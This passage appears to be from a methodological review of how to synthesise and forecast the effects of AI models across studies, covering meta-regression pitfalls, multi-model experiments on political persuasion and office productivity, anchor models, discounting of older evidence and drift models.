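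All this came from one company, with one outcome and monthly records of the same people. A synthesis of 20 studies from different places has much less information to separate the effect of the model from the effect of time. It can still use the placebo idea. The control groups worked without AI, so their performance should not depend on the release date of the model that the other group used. If a regression of control-group speed on release date also slopes upward, the tasks or the participants have changed over time, and the slope for uplift is suspect.

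### Too few studies and too many predictors

Cochrane's handbook advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and suggests at least ten for each predictor. It adds that even ten are too few when the predictor's values are unevenly spread. A regression on six trials can illustrate the calculation but is too small to support a policy.

For AI, the number of models matters more than the number of studies, because release date, compute and capability are properties of the model. The dataset with 40 effects from six models has only six release dates. If models vary around the regression line with a standard deviation of 0.3 and their dates are spaced as in the invented trials, the slope has a standard error of 0.14. An analysis that treats the 40 effects as independent would give a standard error of about 0.06, which could make a slope of 0.16 look statistically significant. The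 multilevel model avoids this mistake.

When studies are few, the Hartung–Knapp method gives more accurate uncertainty estimates. It rescales the standard error according to how closely the results follow the regression line, and uses the t distribution instead of the normal. For the six trials, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, the scaling factor is $\sqrt{2.8/4}$ = 0.84, and the interval for the slope widens from 0.07–0.25 to 0.05–0.27. The factor is below 1 only because the trials happened to lie close to the line. Analysts who set a minimum of 1 for the factor get an interval of 0.03–0.29.

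A permutation test makes even fewer assumptions. The analyst shuffles the release dates among the trials, refits the line each time, and counts how often the slope is at least as steep as the original. Six dates can be ordered in 720 ways, and 18 of them give a slope of 0.16 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 18/720 = 0.025, compared with 0.0008 from the ordinary formula. With four trials, the p-value could never fall below 2/24 = 0.083, which is a good reason not to run a regression on so few.

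Neither method protects an analyst who tries many predictors and reports the best. The extraction form recommended earlier has 13 items. If none of them had any influence and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{13}$, or 49%. The first remedy is to name one or two predictors in advance. An analyst who wants to search can instead include the search in the permutation test, by refitting all 13 regressions after each shuffle and keeping the strongest result. The strongest result from the real data then has to beat most of the results from the shuffled data. This corrects for chance but not for confounding, so a predictor that is confounded with the setting can still pass any significance test.

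### Averages that mislead

Some characteristics vary within studies, and a regression on their averages can give the wrong answer. This is aggregation bias, also called the ecological fallacy. Suppose a trial of an old assistant recruited 80% novices, who gained 0.20, while its experts gained 0.10. A later trial of a better assistant recruited 20% novices, who gained 0.50, while its experts gained 0.40. In both trials novices gained 0.10 more than experts. But the overall effects are 0.18 and 0.42, so a regression on the share of novices would have a negative slope, wrongly implying that AI helps novices less.

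The remedy is to calculate the difference in effect between novices and experts within each trial, then pool those differences. This requires the original data or results reported by subgroup. Cochrane's handbook treats within-study comparisons as more reliable than comparisons between studies. Release date usually doesn't have this problem because everyone in a trial has the same model. The exception is a trial where participants can switch between models, such as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Assigning that trial a single date or capability score would be largely guesswork.

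### Lines that bend or jump

The effects of AI may not follow a straight line. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so they flatten as they approach it, which is one reason to regress log odds instead of percentages. Progress can also speed up. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to their capability scores and found that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that had none, so the bend is suggestive at best. If the acceleration is real, uplift that is linear in capability would still curve upward when plotted against release date.

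Regressing on training compute has similar problems. Among the main developers' models, Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log odds of a correct answer for the smaller half of the models and 0.47 for the larger half. A single slope fitted to both halves would mislead an analyst about the effect of compute at the frontier.

Some measures go up and then down, as Keough's sycophancy scores for Gemini did. A straight line through the three generations rises by 0.06 per generation, which makes it look as if the scores barely changed.

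The six invented trials also can't show whether the effect grew steadily or jumped. The regression on setting alone, which left a residual Q of 3.3, is the same calculation as a regression with a single jump between the third and fourth models. A sudden improvement at that point, perhaps from a new type of model, therefore fits nearly as well as steady growth. The jump gives an estimate of 0.38 for the newest model and steady growth gives 0.45. The gap widens for later models, so the choice of shape matters for any forecast.

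An analyst should plot every effect against its predictor, labelling the points by developer and setting, before choosing the shape of the regression curve. The analyst can include a step at a particular date if there is an outside reason to expect a jump then, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and if they chose the step before seeing the results. Flexible curves need many more studies than straight lines, and with a dozen they will mostly fit noise.

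### When to trust the slope

Most analyses in this field will have too few trials to estimate a slope well. Suppose the true slope is 0.16 a year, each trial has a standard error of 0.10, and true effects scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2. Detecting the slope with 80% probability would take about 30 trials, each testing a different model, spread evenly over two and a half years. If the setting were as strongly correlated with date as in the example above, it would take about 130 trials.

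A slope based on that many models deserves some confidence if field and laboratory studies, and small and large models, appear throughout the period. The analyst should also refit the line leaving out one model at a time, then one developer at a time, since a slope that depends on one company's products describes only that company's models. If the slope keeps its sign and rough size through these checks, and the control groups show no trend of their own, it reasonably describes how effects changed over the dates the studies cover, though it isn't evidence of what caused the change.

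Reviewers of smaller literatures can report the plot, the slope with a Hartung–Knapp interval, and the correlations between predictors, and present the result as a hypothesis. The most direct way to test it is to give models of different ages to people from the same pool, working on the same set of tasks, so that the setting cannot change with release date.

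## Testing many models in one experiment

One team can remove most of the confounding between studies by randomly assigning each person to one of several models or a control group and giving everyone the same tasks. In tests without human participants, such as jailbreak tests, the team can give every model the same items.

The analysis has two levels:

$$y_{im} = \alpha + \theta_m + \varepsilon_{im}, \qquad \theta_m = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_m + u_m$$

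Here $y_{im}$ is the outcome of person $i$, who worked with model $m$, and $\alpha$ is the control group's average. The second equation is a meta-regression with each model's effect, $\theta_m$, in place of each trial's effect.

If the six invented trials had been one experiment, all six models would have been tested in the same setting, and the standard error of the slope would have stayed at 0.05 instead of doubling to 0.10. The models could also have shared one control group. An error in that group's average shifts all the effects by the same amount, so it doesn't change the slope, but it does make the effects' errors correlated. An analyst who adds such an experiment to a synthesis should therefore enter a covariance of $s^2/n_c$ between each pair of effects, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and $n_c$ is the size of the control group.

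The experiment randomises people but not the training compute of models, so compute can still be correlated with the models' other characteristics.

### Persuasion and the scale of the model

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this type. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three studies with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for an average of nine minutes with a model told to persuade them, and rated it again. A model's effect is the difference in final agreement between its participants and a control group, in percentage points.

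To measure the influence of scale, they estimated each model's effect relative to the control group in the same study. They then regressed these effects on the logarithm of training compute, with a separate intercept for each study so that differences between the studies could not create a slope. A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line.

| Models in the regression | Gain in persuasion per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
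|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models, all given the same post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the cleanest estimate of the effect of scale. The team trained open models of very different sizes on the same 100,000 general-purpose dialogues, so compute varied while post-training did not. In the third row, each company had post-trained its models in its own undisclosed way. That row's interval includes 1.83, so it does not show that scale stops mattering for commercial models. The row also covers only seven models, and outsiders estimated the compute for most of them.

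Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. They had about the same training compute, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Based on the pooled slope, that gain would otherwise take about 160 times as much compute. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had an estimated five and twelve times its compute. Post-training helped small models too. When a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o, which had about 50 times the compute.

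Suppose post-training has a quality $P_m$ that adds $\gamma$ points per unit. A regression on compute alone then estimates

$$\beta_1 + \gamma\,\frac{\text{cov}(x, P)}{\text{var}(x)}$$

The second term is positive if the companies with the most compute also do the best post-training, and negative if they put more effort into a mid-sized product. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

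The right slope depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know what larger training runs do alone should use 1.83, although it comes from lightly tuned models that few people would use as products. An official asking about the next commercial release can't rely on any of the three. Hackenburg and colleagues project that models with 10 and 100 times the compute of the current frontier would be 1.59 and 3.19 points more persuasive, from a baseline of 10.6. Those projections leave out further improvement in post-training, which added more than 3.19 points between the two versions of GPT-4o.

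### Why the pooled null was a poor forecast

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, whose literature search ended in May 2025, found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (g = 0.02). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments run with six recent models between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with either an AI or a human persuader, both available on the same platform at the same time.

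| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The pooled mean does not predict the result of a single new study. If the twelve effects were about equally precise, the published interval and I² imply a standard deviation of about 0.11 between true effects. The prediction interval then runs from roughly −0.23 to 0.28. Assuming that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the lead over debaters is a g of 0.18, inside the interval, and the lead over online workers is 0.33, just outside it. A reader who had seen this interval would have been much less surprised by these leads, though it allowed equally for a human lead of the same size.

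The meta-analysis could not have found the trend by regression either. Hölbling and colleagues fitted a regression on model family, message format and topic together, which explained 82% of the variance between studies. In that regression, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were 0.22 more persuasive than GPT-4, and single messages were 0.49 less persuasive than conversations. But each of the seven papers had its own combination of family, format and topic, so a regression with six coefficients could reproduce almost any pattern. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the regression may be overfitted.

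Format probably explains much of the difference between the pooled null and the new result. In seven of the twelve effects, participants read a single message, usually of under 200 words, so the AI could not write much more than a human. In the 2026 conversations, the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The null may have been correct for short messages, and might still be.

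Newer models also seem to explain some of the change. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video on immigration. The chatbots raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study in a similar setting, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

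### Thirteen models and one control group

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, applied the same design to office work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as correcting a report or analysing a test, which took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned them to one of 13 models or to a control group without AI, and experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. The headline results are that task time fell by 8% for each year of model progress and by 6.3% for each tenfold increase in compute. (The compute coefficient implies 5.9% less time, which is the same as 6.3% more speed.)

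| Outcome | Slope | People in the regression | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log task time | Per year of release date | AI users and controls | −0.083 (0.040) |
| Log task time | Per tenfold compute | AI users only | −0.061 (0.059) |
| Grade, analytical tasks | Per year of release date | AI users and controls | +0.38 (0.11) |
| Grade, analytical tasks | Per tenfold compute | AI users only | −0.03 (0.15) |
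| Grade of the AI working alone | Per tenfold compute | None | +0.51 (0.16) |

The release-date regressions include the control group, which Merali coded as month zero (November 2022, when ChatGPT launched), but have no separate term for having AI. They therefore treat people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so any benefit that is the same for all 13 models makes the fitted line steeper. For example, suppose a third of participants are controls and the models' release dates average 20 months after November 2022, with a standard deviation of 8 months. A one-off benefit $J$ from every model would then produce a slope of about $0.41J$ a year.

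AI raised grades on analytical tasks by 0.82 points on average, which would give a slope of 0.33 a year even if the models had not improved. The measured slope is 0.38, so the one-off benefit of having any AI could account for nearly all of it. For time, AI saved an average of 143 seconds from a control average of about 1,600, or 0.09 in logs. That one-off benefit would give a slope of −0.04 a year, nearly half of the measured −0.083, and the rest is about one standard error from zero. There is some evidence of real progress, because release date predicted task time better than simply having AI did, which would be unlikely if all 13 models were equally useful.

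One more term separates the two effects:

$$\ln t_i = a + J A_i + b\,A_i\,(d_i - \bar d)$$

$A_i$ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest, $d_i$ is the release date of the person's model, and $\bar d$ is the average date. $J$ is then the effect of a model released on the average date, and only differences between AI users determine $b$.

The regressions on compute avoid the problem by leaving out the controls, but they are imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute on task time runs from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase. Merali subtracts the compute effect from the release-date effect and attributes 56% of progress to compute and 44% to better algorithms. Because the compute estimate excludes the controls and the release-date estimate includes them, part of the "algorithmic" share may be the one-off benefit of having AI. Given the uncertainty in the compute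 effect alone, compute's share could be anywhere from below 0% to above 100%.

Merali also forecasts that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, starting from an 81% gain in earnings per minute and adding 8% a year. The yearly figure may count some of the starting gain twice. The 81% comes from dividing a gain of $0.56 a minute by a regression constant of $0.69. Dividing by the control group's actual average of $0.98 gives 57%. With a starting gain of 57% and a yearly increase of 4%, the same method gives a forecast of about 10%.

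The result on quality is more secure. Stronger models did better work alone, and the best averaged over 6 out of 7. People using AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people without it. The interval for the change in assisted quality per tenfold increase in compute runs from −0.33 to 0.27, well below the 0.51 gain for models working alone. Merali concludes that users lower the quality of the strongest models' work. The plain chat interface and a bonus that required only a grade of 5 may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a model's benchmark scores can't substitute for measuring its effect on the people who use it.

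### How many models, and how many people

A fixed budget can pay for many models with a few people each or a few models with many people each. For estimating a slope, the approximate standard error is

$$SE(\hat\beta_1)^2 \approx \frac{1}{\text{var}(x)}\left(\frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{s^2}{N}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $N$ is the total number of people using them, and $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the models' true effects around the line. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, provide a value for $\sigma_m$. They tested single written messages from 24 models on 25,982 people, and estimated that models of the same size differed with a standard deviation of 0.98 points. The table uses that figure, an assumed standard deviation of 20 points between people, and models whose compute has a standard deviation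 of one power of ten.

| People using AI | 4 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 48,000 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

With four models, increasing the number of people sixteenfold from 3,000 reduces the standard error only from 0.61 to 0.50. Keeping 3,000 people and increasing the number of models to ten reduces it more. Experiments on commercial models need to be larger still, because the models' post-training varies. If $\sigma_m$ were 2.5 points, about what the gap between the two GPT-4o versions suggests, ten models and 12,000 people would give a standard error of 0.81, half the size of the pooled slope.

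Testing fewer models is better when the question concerns particular models. Merali had roughly 24 AI users per model, enough to look for a slope but not to rank the 13 models. If log task time has a standard deviation of 0.5, each model's effect has a standard error of about 0.11. A buyer choosing between two products would do better to test only those two, on several hundred people each.

Experiments need to sample messages as well as models. In the 2024 experiment, messages from the same model on the same issue varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and each model had written only 30 messages. Showing those messages to more readers would not have reduced this source of error. Conversations avoid the problem because the model writes new text for each participant.

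### Keeping an old model in every new experiment

An experiment on current models is soon out of date, and the next one will have different participants and perhaps different tasks. An anchor is an older model that researchers include again in each new experiment so that they can link the results. If old model A and anchor R were in the first experiment, and new model B and R in the second, the improvement from A to B is

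$$(\theta_B - \theta_R)_{\text{second}} - (\theta_A - \theta_R)_{\text{first}}$$

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had this role in all three of the 2025 persuasion studies. Chen and colleagues got an anchor by accident, because Grok 4 was in both of their studies. They launched the first, with four models, in August 2025, and ran the second in November because developers had released a new generation soon after the first began. Three companies had new models by then, but xAI's entry was still Grok 4. The table gives the effects on opinions about the minimum wage, in percentage points.

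| Developer | August model | November model | Change | Change relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9 | 16.7 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| OpenAI | 11.7 | 14.5 | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Google | 14.1 | 13.6 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| xAI (Grok 4 both times) | 12.7 | 10.7 | −2.0 | 0 |

The new models gained 1.0 point on average in the direct comparison, and 3.0 points after correcting for the change in the anchor, Grok 4. The correction is uncertain because the change in Grok 4's result has a standard error of 1.8 points, and that error affects all three rows equally. Using two or three anchors would reduce it.

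Changes in the protocol also have to affect the anchor the same way they affect the other models. In August, every chatbot argued against raising the minimum wage, but in November each one argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 9.3 points when arguing for a policy and by 3.9 when arguing against one. Because the gap between models depends on which side they argue, using Grok 4 as the anchor can't fully correct for the switch, and the 3.0 is only suggestive. An anchor works best when the protocol also stays the same.

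A closed model makes a poor anchor because its developer can withdraw or alter it. Researchers can store an open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and run it for as long as they have suitable hardware. They also need to keep the same post-training, prompt, sampling settings and interface. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that reproducing a study of a closed model depends on saved logs, prompts and metadata.

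Eventually an old anchor becomes so weak that participants stop taking it seriously. Researchers can then run the old and new anchors together once before dropping the old one. Each such link adds error. Four links, each with an independent standard error of 1.8 points, would have a combined standard error of 3.6 points, which is more than the gain between most generations.

Researchers should also recruit new control groups for each experiment. In August, a technical fault replaced Chen and colleagues' minimum-wage video with a blank page, so they used the video's effect from an earlier study with nearly the same setup, which was 9.7 points. When they reweighted that result to match the new participants, it fell to 5.9, even though the two samples looked similar on most characteristics. The AI effect was 13.6 points, so AI came out ahead either way, but its estimated lead over the video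 nearly doubled, from 3.9 to 7.7 points. For the same reason, researchers who add a model partway through an experiment should compare it only with people assigned to other conditions during the same weeks.

### Cost, and the limits of one setting

These experiments are expensive because each added model or setting requires more participants. The 2026 persuasion study paid its ordinary participants about £12 an hour, or roughly £50,000 for their time in conversation. It paid canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Merali paid $15 to $30 for a task of under half an hour. At those rates, testing 13 models with 1,000 professionals each would cost $195,000 to $390,000 in payments. Merali's screening rejected about 90% of applicants, so a study of that size would need around 130,000 applicants. Tasks that take days, where recent AI agents probably make the most difference,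 would cost far more.

Even a large, perfectly randomised experiment covers only one setting. The 2024 study of written messages found that frontier models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and that staying on topic and writing coherently could explain the larger models' advantage. Its prediction of an "imminent ceiling" for single messages may have been right, but the study gave little evidence about conversations, where GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than in a single message. The gain in persuasiveness from model size also varied by topic, averaging 1.26 points per unit of log model size with a standard deviation of 0.87 across the ten issues.

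Giving every model the same prompt can still favor some models over others. In the 2025 study, telling models to rely on facts and evidence increased their effect by an average of 2.3 points. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt and found no overall gain, because the change varied by model. In their November study, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 led with the plain prompt but was far behind with the other, so a team that used only one prompt would have reported a ranking that partly reflected its choice of prompt.

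When the 2026 researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders had dropped to 1.5. An experiment that measures only immediate opinions can't show whether newer models produce more lasting change.

Researchers can reduce these problems by crossing models with other conditions, for example by testing each of ten models with two prompts and three types of task. That divides the participants among 60 cells, but all of them still contribute to the estimated slope, and the analyst can estimate how much the slope varies between prompts and tasks. Variation between research teams remains, and measuring it requires several teams to test overlapping sets of models, with each team using its own participants and tasks. An analyst can then pool the slopes, or the differences from a shared anchor, in a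 random-effects analysis that counts each experiment as one study, however many models it tested.

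## Giving older evidence less weight and predicting the effect of a new model

Few reviewers can commission an experiment on many models. Most have published results, mainly on models that people have stopped using, and need to estimate the effect of the newest model or the next one. Biostatisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a new drug trial often has a small control group that data from older trials could enlarge. Medical regulators remain wary of this practice. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 European and US regulatory guidelines, 30 of which raised the worry that earlier patients and new ones aren't comparable.

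### Dropping old studies

The simplest rule is to drop trials of models released before a cut-off date. Keeping only models released within a year of the newest leaves three of the six invented trials, with a mean of 0.38 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.50). The estimate depends heavily on the cut-off, since keeping only the newest model gives 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70).

Under a "test-then-pool" rule, the analyst tests whether old and new results differ, discards the old ones if the test finds a difference, and otherwise pools everything at full weight. With trials this small, the test misses most real changes. Suppose the true effect grows by 0.16 in a year and the analyst compares two trials run a year apart. The difference between their estimates has a standard error of 0.14, so the test detects the growth only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the analyst pools the outdated trial at full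 weight.

### Discounting by age

A power prior replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a dial. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, raise the likelihood of each old dataset $D_k$ to a power between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D_1,\dots,D_K) \propto \pi_0(\theta)\prod_k L(\theta \mid D_k)^{a_k}$$

Here $\theta$ is the effect, $\pi_0$ is the analyst's belief before seeing any data, and $L$ is the likelihood. A power of 1 counts the old data in full and a power of 0 ignores them. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the power $a_0$ to mean that an old study of $n_0$ patients counts as $a_0 \times n_0$ patients.

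For results with normal errors, raising the likelihood to the power $a_k$ is the same as multiplying the study's weight by $a_k$. The estimate is then a weighted average, and the analyst can tie the discount to the model's age:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum a_k w_k y_k}{\sum a_k w_k}, \qquad SE(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum a_k w_k}}, \qquad a_k = 2^{-\text{age}_k/h}$$

The half-life $h$ is the time it takes a study to lose half its weight. With a half-life of one year, the weights of the six trials, from oldest to newest, are multiplied by 0.18, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.71 and 1. The oldest trial had 100 participants but counts as if it had 18. The estimate for the newest model is 0.33, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.44.

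| Half-life | Estimate for the newest model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| One year | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| Six months | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 |
| Three months | 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| Newest trial only | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

The formula does not determine which row to use. Ibrahim and Chen recommend against relying on a single choice, and a later review, *The Power Prior* (Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, 2015), advises always including the two extremes of no borrowing and full borrowing. An analyst can also treat the discount as unknown and estimate it. In *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* (2012), Ibrahim, Chen and Chu report that, in their experience, this gave much the same results as a fixed value and was probably not worth the extra computation.

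The same paper shows how hard it is to judge whether old data still apply. It combines two trials of high-dose interferon for melanoma, the second designed to confirm the first. The treatment was identical and the patients were closely matched on age, tumour depth and other characteristics. Yet the hazard ratio for survival, comparing untreated patients with treated ones, was 1.32 in the first trial and 1.00 in the second. If results can differ this much with the same drug, then having similar participants is only weak evidence that a result from an old AI model still holds for a new one.

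Discounting by age alone also gives too much influence to large old studies. If the oldest of the six trials had been four times as large, its discounted weight would be 71, close to the newest trial's 100, and the estimate would fall from 0.33 to 0.29. The remedy is to think about how far the effect may have moved. If it wanders by a standard deviation of $\omega$ a year, a single old result tells the analyst about the current effect with variance $SE^2 + \omega^2 \times \text{age}$, so its discount should be

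$$a = \frac{SE^2}{SE^2+\omega^2\times\text{age}}$$

For a trial with a standard error of 0.10, halving the weight after one year amounts to assuming that $\omega$ is 0.10. Under the same assumption, a trial with four times as many people should keep only a fifth of its original weight, because recruiting more people for a study of an old model can't reduce the uncertainty about how the effect has changed since.

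### Why the weighted average still lags

A weighted average of old results estimates the effect of a model whose age equals the weighted average age of the evidence. With a one-year half-life, that age is 0.78 years for the six trials, compared with 1.25 years without discounting. If effects rise by 0.16 a year, the estimate falls short of the newest model's effect by about 0.16 × 0.78 = 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the plain average. A shorter half-life shrinks the gap, but closing it completely means giving the old trials no weight, which leaves the analyst relying on one trial. The fitted trend's estimate, 0.45 (0.31 to 0.59), avoids the lag because the old trials are used to estimate the slope.

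The interval around the weighted average does not account for this, because it is calculated as if all the trials estimate one effect. Its upper limit here is 0.44, just below the trend's estimate for the same model.

Giving older trials less weight is still safer than fitting a trend line when the slope is small or uncertain. For the newest of the six models, the weighted average has a smaller expected squared error if the true slope is below about 0.07 a year, because the trend line then adds more variance than it removes in squared bias. If true effects also scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.16, the slope estimated from the six trials. The trend line's advantage therefore depends on the scatter being small, and six trials are too few to establish that.

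Weighting also leads to smaller errors than extending a trend line when the trend reverses, and it is safer when the trend's cause is unclear. Keough's sycophancy scores for Gemini models rose and then fell. A line through the first two generations predicts 3.38 for the third, while an average that gives the older result half weight predicts 2.39. The actual score was 2.01. A weighted average stays within the range of past results, which is a serious limitation when effects climb steadily but helps when they don't. It is also less risky if recent studies moved to laboratories or easier tasks, because it doesn't project that change into the future.

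### Letting new data overrule old data

A meta-analytic-predictive prior is a prediction of the true effect in a new study, expressed as a distribution and derived from a random-effects meta-analysis of the old studies. The analyst uses it as the starting belief about the effect, then updates it with the new study's data. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and the free software for it.

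The first five invented trials have a mean of 0.20 and a tau squared of 0.006. The predicted effect for a sixth model is roughly normal around 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10. (A full Bayesian analysis would give a wider distribution, since tau squared is hard to estimate from five trials.) Combining the normal prediction with the newest trial's result of 0.50 gives an updated estimate of 0.35.

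That is a compromise between two numbers that disagree, and the analyst may suspect that the old trials have simply stopped being relevant. The robust version allows for this by mixing in a second, vague distribution $p_V$:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(\theta) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{MAP}}(\theta) + w\,p_V(\theta)$$

The weight $w$ is the probability, judged before seeing the new data, that the old evidence is irrelevant to the new model. Suppose $w$ is 0.2 and the vague distribution carries as much information as a trial with one person in each group. The newest result is surprising given the old evidence, so the probability of irrelevance rises from 20% to 31%, and the estimate becomes 0.39 (0.22 to 0.63). If $w$ is 0.5 instead, the estimate is 0.44.

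This suits AI research because the discount depends on how the new model behaves. The old results make the estimate more precise if the new model behaves like the old ones, and count for less if it doesn't. But the method can't help until there is a first study of the new model. It also assumes that the old and new studies are exchangeable, so without the new trial it would predict 0.20 for a model that most people would expect to do better.

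### Models in which the effect drifts

A drift model lets the effect change from one period to the next. Analysts already use such models in platform trials, which test several treatments against a shared control group and let treatments join and leave over time. When a treatment joins late, most of the control patients have already enrolled, and the disease or the standard of care may have changed since then. *The Bayesian Time Machine* (Saville, 2023) presents a method that uses all the control patients, including those who enrolled earlier. Berry Consultants, Saville's statistical firm, traces the method to comparisons of athletes from different eras, who are linked by overlapping careers.

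The model gives every treatment $j$ an effect $\theta_j$ and every period $t$ a shift $\alpha_t$, which applies to all patients in that period. It counts periods backwards from the present and ties each shift to its neighbours:

$$\alpha_1=0, \qquad \alpha_t \sim N(2\alpha_{t-1}-\alpha_{t-2},\ \sigma^2_{\text{drift}})$$

The expected value, $2\alpha_{t-1}-\alpha_{t-2}$, continues the straight line through the shifts in the previous two periods. If $\sigma_{\text{drift}}$ is zero, the shifts lie exactly on a line, and if it is large, each shift is estimated mostly from its own period's data. The data determine how much smoothing to apply.

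Saville tested the time machine on simulated trials of five treatments over ten periods. Using only the controls who enrolled alongside the fifth treatment gave unbiased but imprecise estimates. Pooling all the controls gave precise estimates that were badly biased when response rates rose steadily. The time machine was nearly unbiased, and its power and squared error were about 20% better than when using only the concurrent controls. It needs enough overlap between treatments to work. In PRINCIPLE, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, it added nothing to the estimate for the drug budesonide because the drift was too uncertain.

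All the methods in that comparison assume that each treatment's effect stays constant. An AI researcher can accept this for a fixed model version and use the time machine to adjust for changes in the control group's tasks and skills between experiments. An anchor model included in every experiment provides the overlap. The assumption fails for a product such as "ChatGPT", whose effect changes as its developer updates it.

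For a synthesis of published contrasts, the analyst can put the drift on the effect itself. In the simplest version, a random walk, each half-year's effect equals the previous one plus a random step:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1}+\eta_t, \qquad \eta_t\sim N(0,\omega^2)$$

The running estimate moves part of the way towards each new result. With random-walk steps of 0.10 per half-year in the invented trials, that share settles at 62%. The estimate before the last trial is 0.29, and the newest result of 0.50 raises it to 0.42 (0.26 to 0.57). Each update keeps only 38% of the earlier estimate, so old results lose half their influence in about four months. A random walk is therefore a form of age weighting whose half-life depends on how fast the effect changes and how precise the trials are. Its estimate also lags behind the changing effect, though less than weighting with a one-year half-life does.

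### Predicting a model one year ahead

An official planning next year's contract needs the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet. The fitted line gives 0.25 + 0.16 × 2.25 = 0.61 for a model released a year after the newest one. The standard error grows with the distance from the middle of the data:

$$SE = 0.10\sqrt{\frac16+\frac{(3.5-1.25)^2}{4.375}} = 0.115$$

The 95% interval is 0.38 to 0.84, or a speed gain of 47% to 131%. Age weighting predicts the same 0.33 for next year's model as for this year's, because all the trials get a year older and their relative weights don't change. Only the interval widens, to 0.17 to 0.49. The random walk's prediction also stays the same, at 0.42, but its interval is 0.10 to 0.74.

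The trend's interval is much too narrow because it assumes the straight line is correct. Two other curves fit the six trials about as well.

| Shape | Misfit (residual Q) | Newest model | Model one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump halfway, then level | 3.3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Straight line | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Exponential growth | 2.6 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

All three curves miss the data by less than sampling error alone would produce. Their predictions differ by 0.11 for the newest model and by 0.57 a year later, which is more than the width of the trend's interval. The predictions for a year later range from 47% faster to 159% faster.

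The interval is also only for the average effect at that date. If true effects vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is consistent with the six trials, the prediction interval for a single new effect runs from −0.03 to 1.25.

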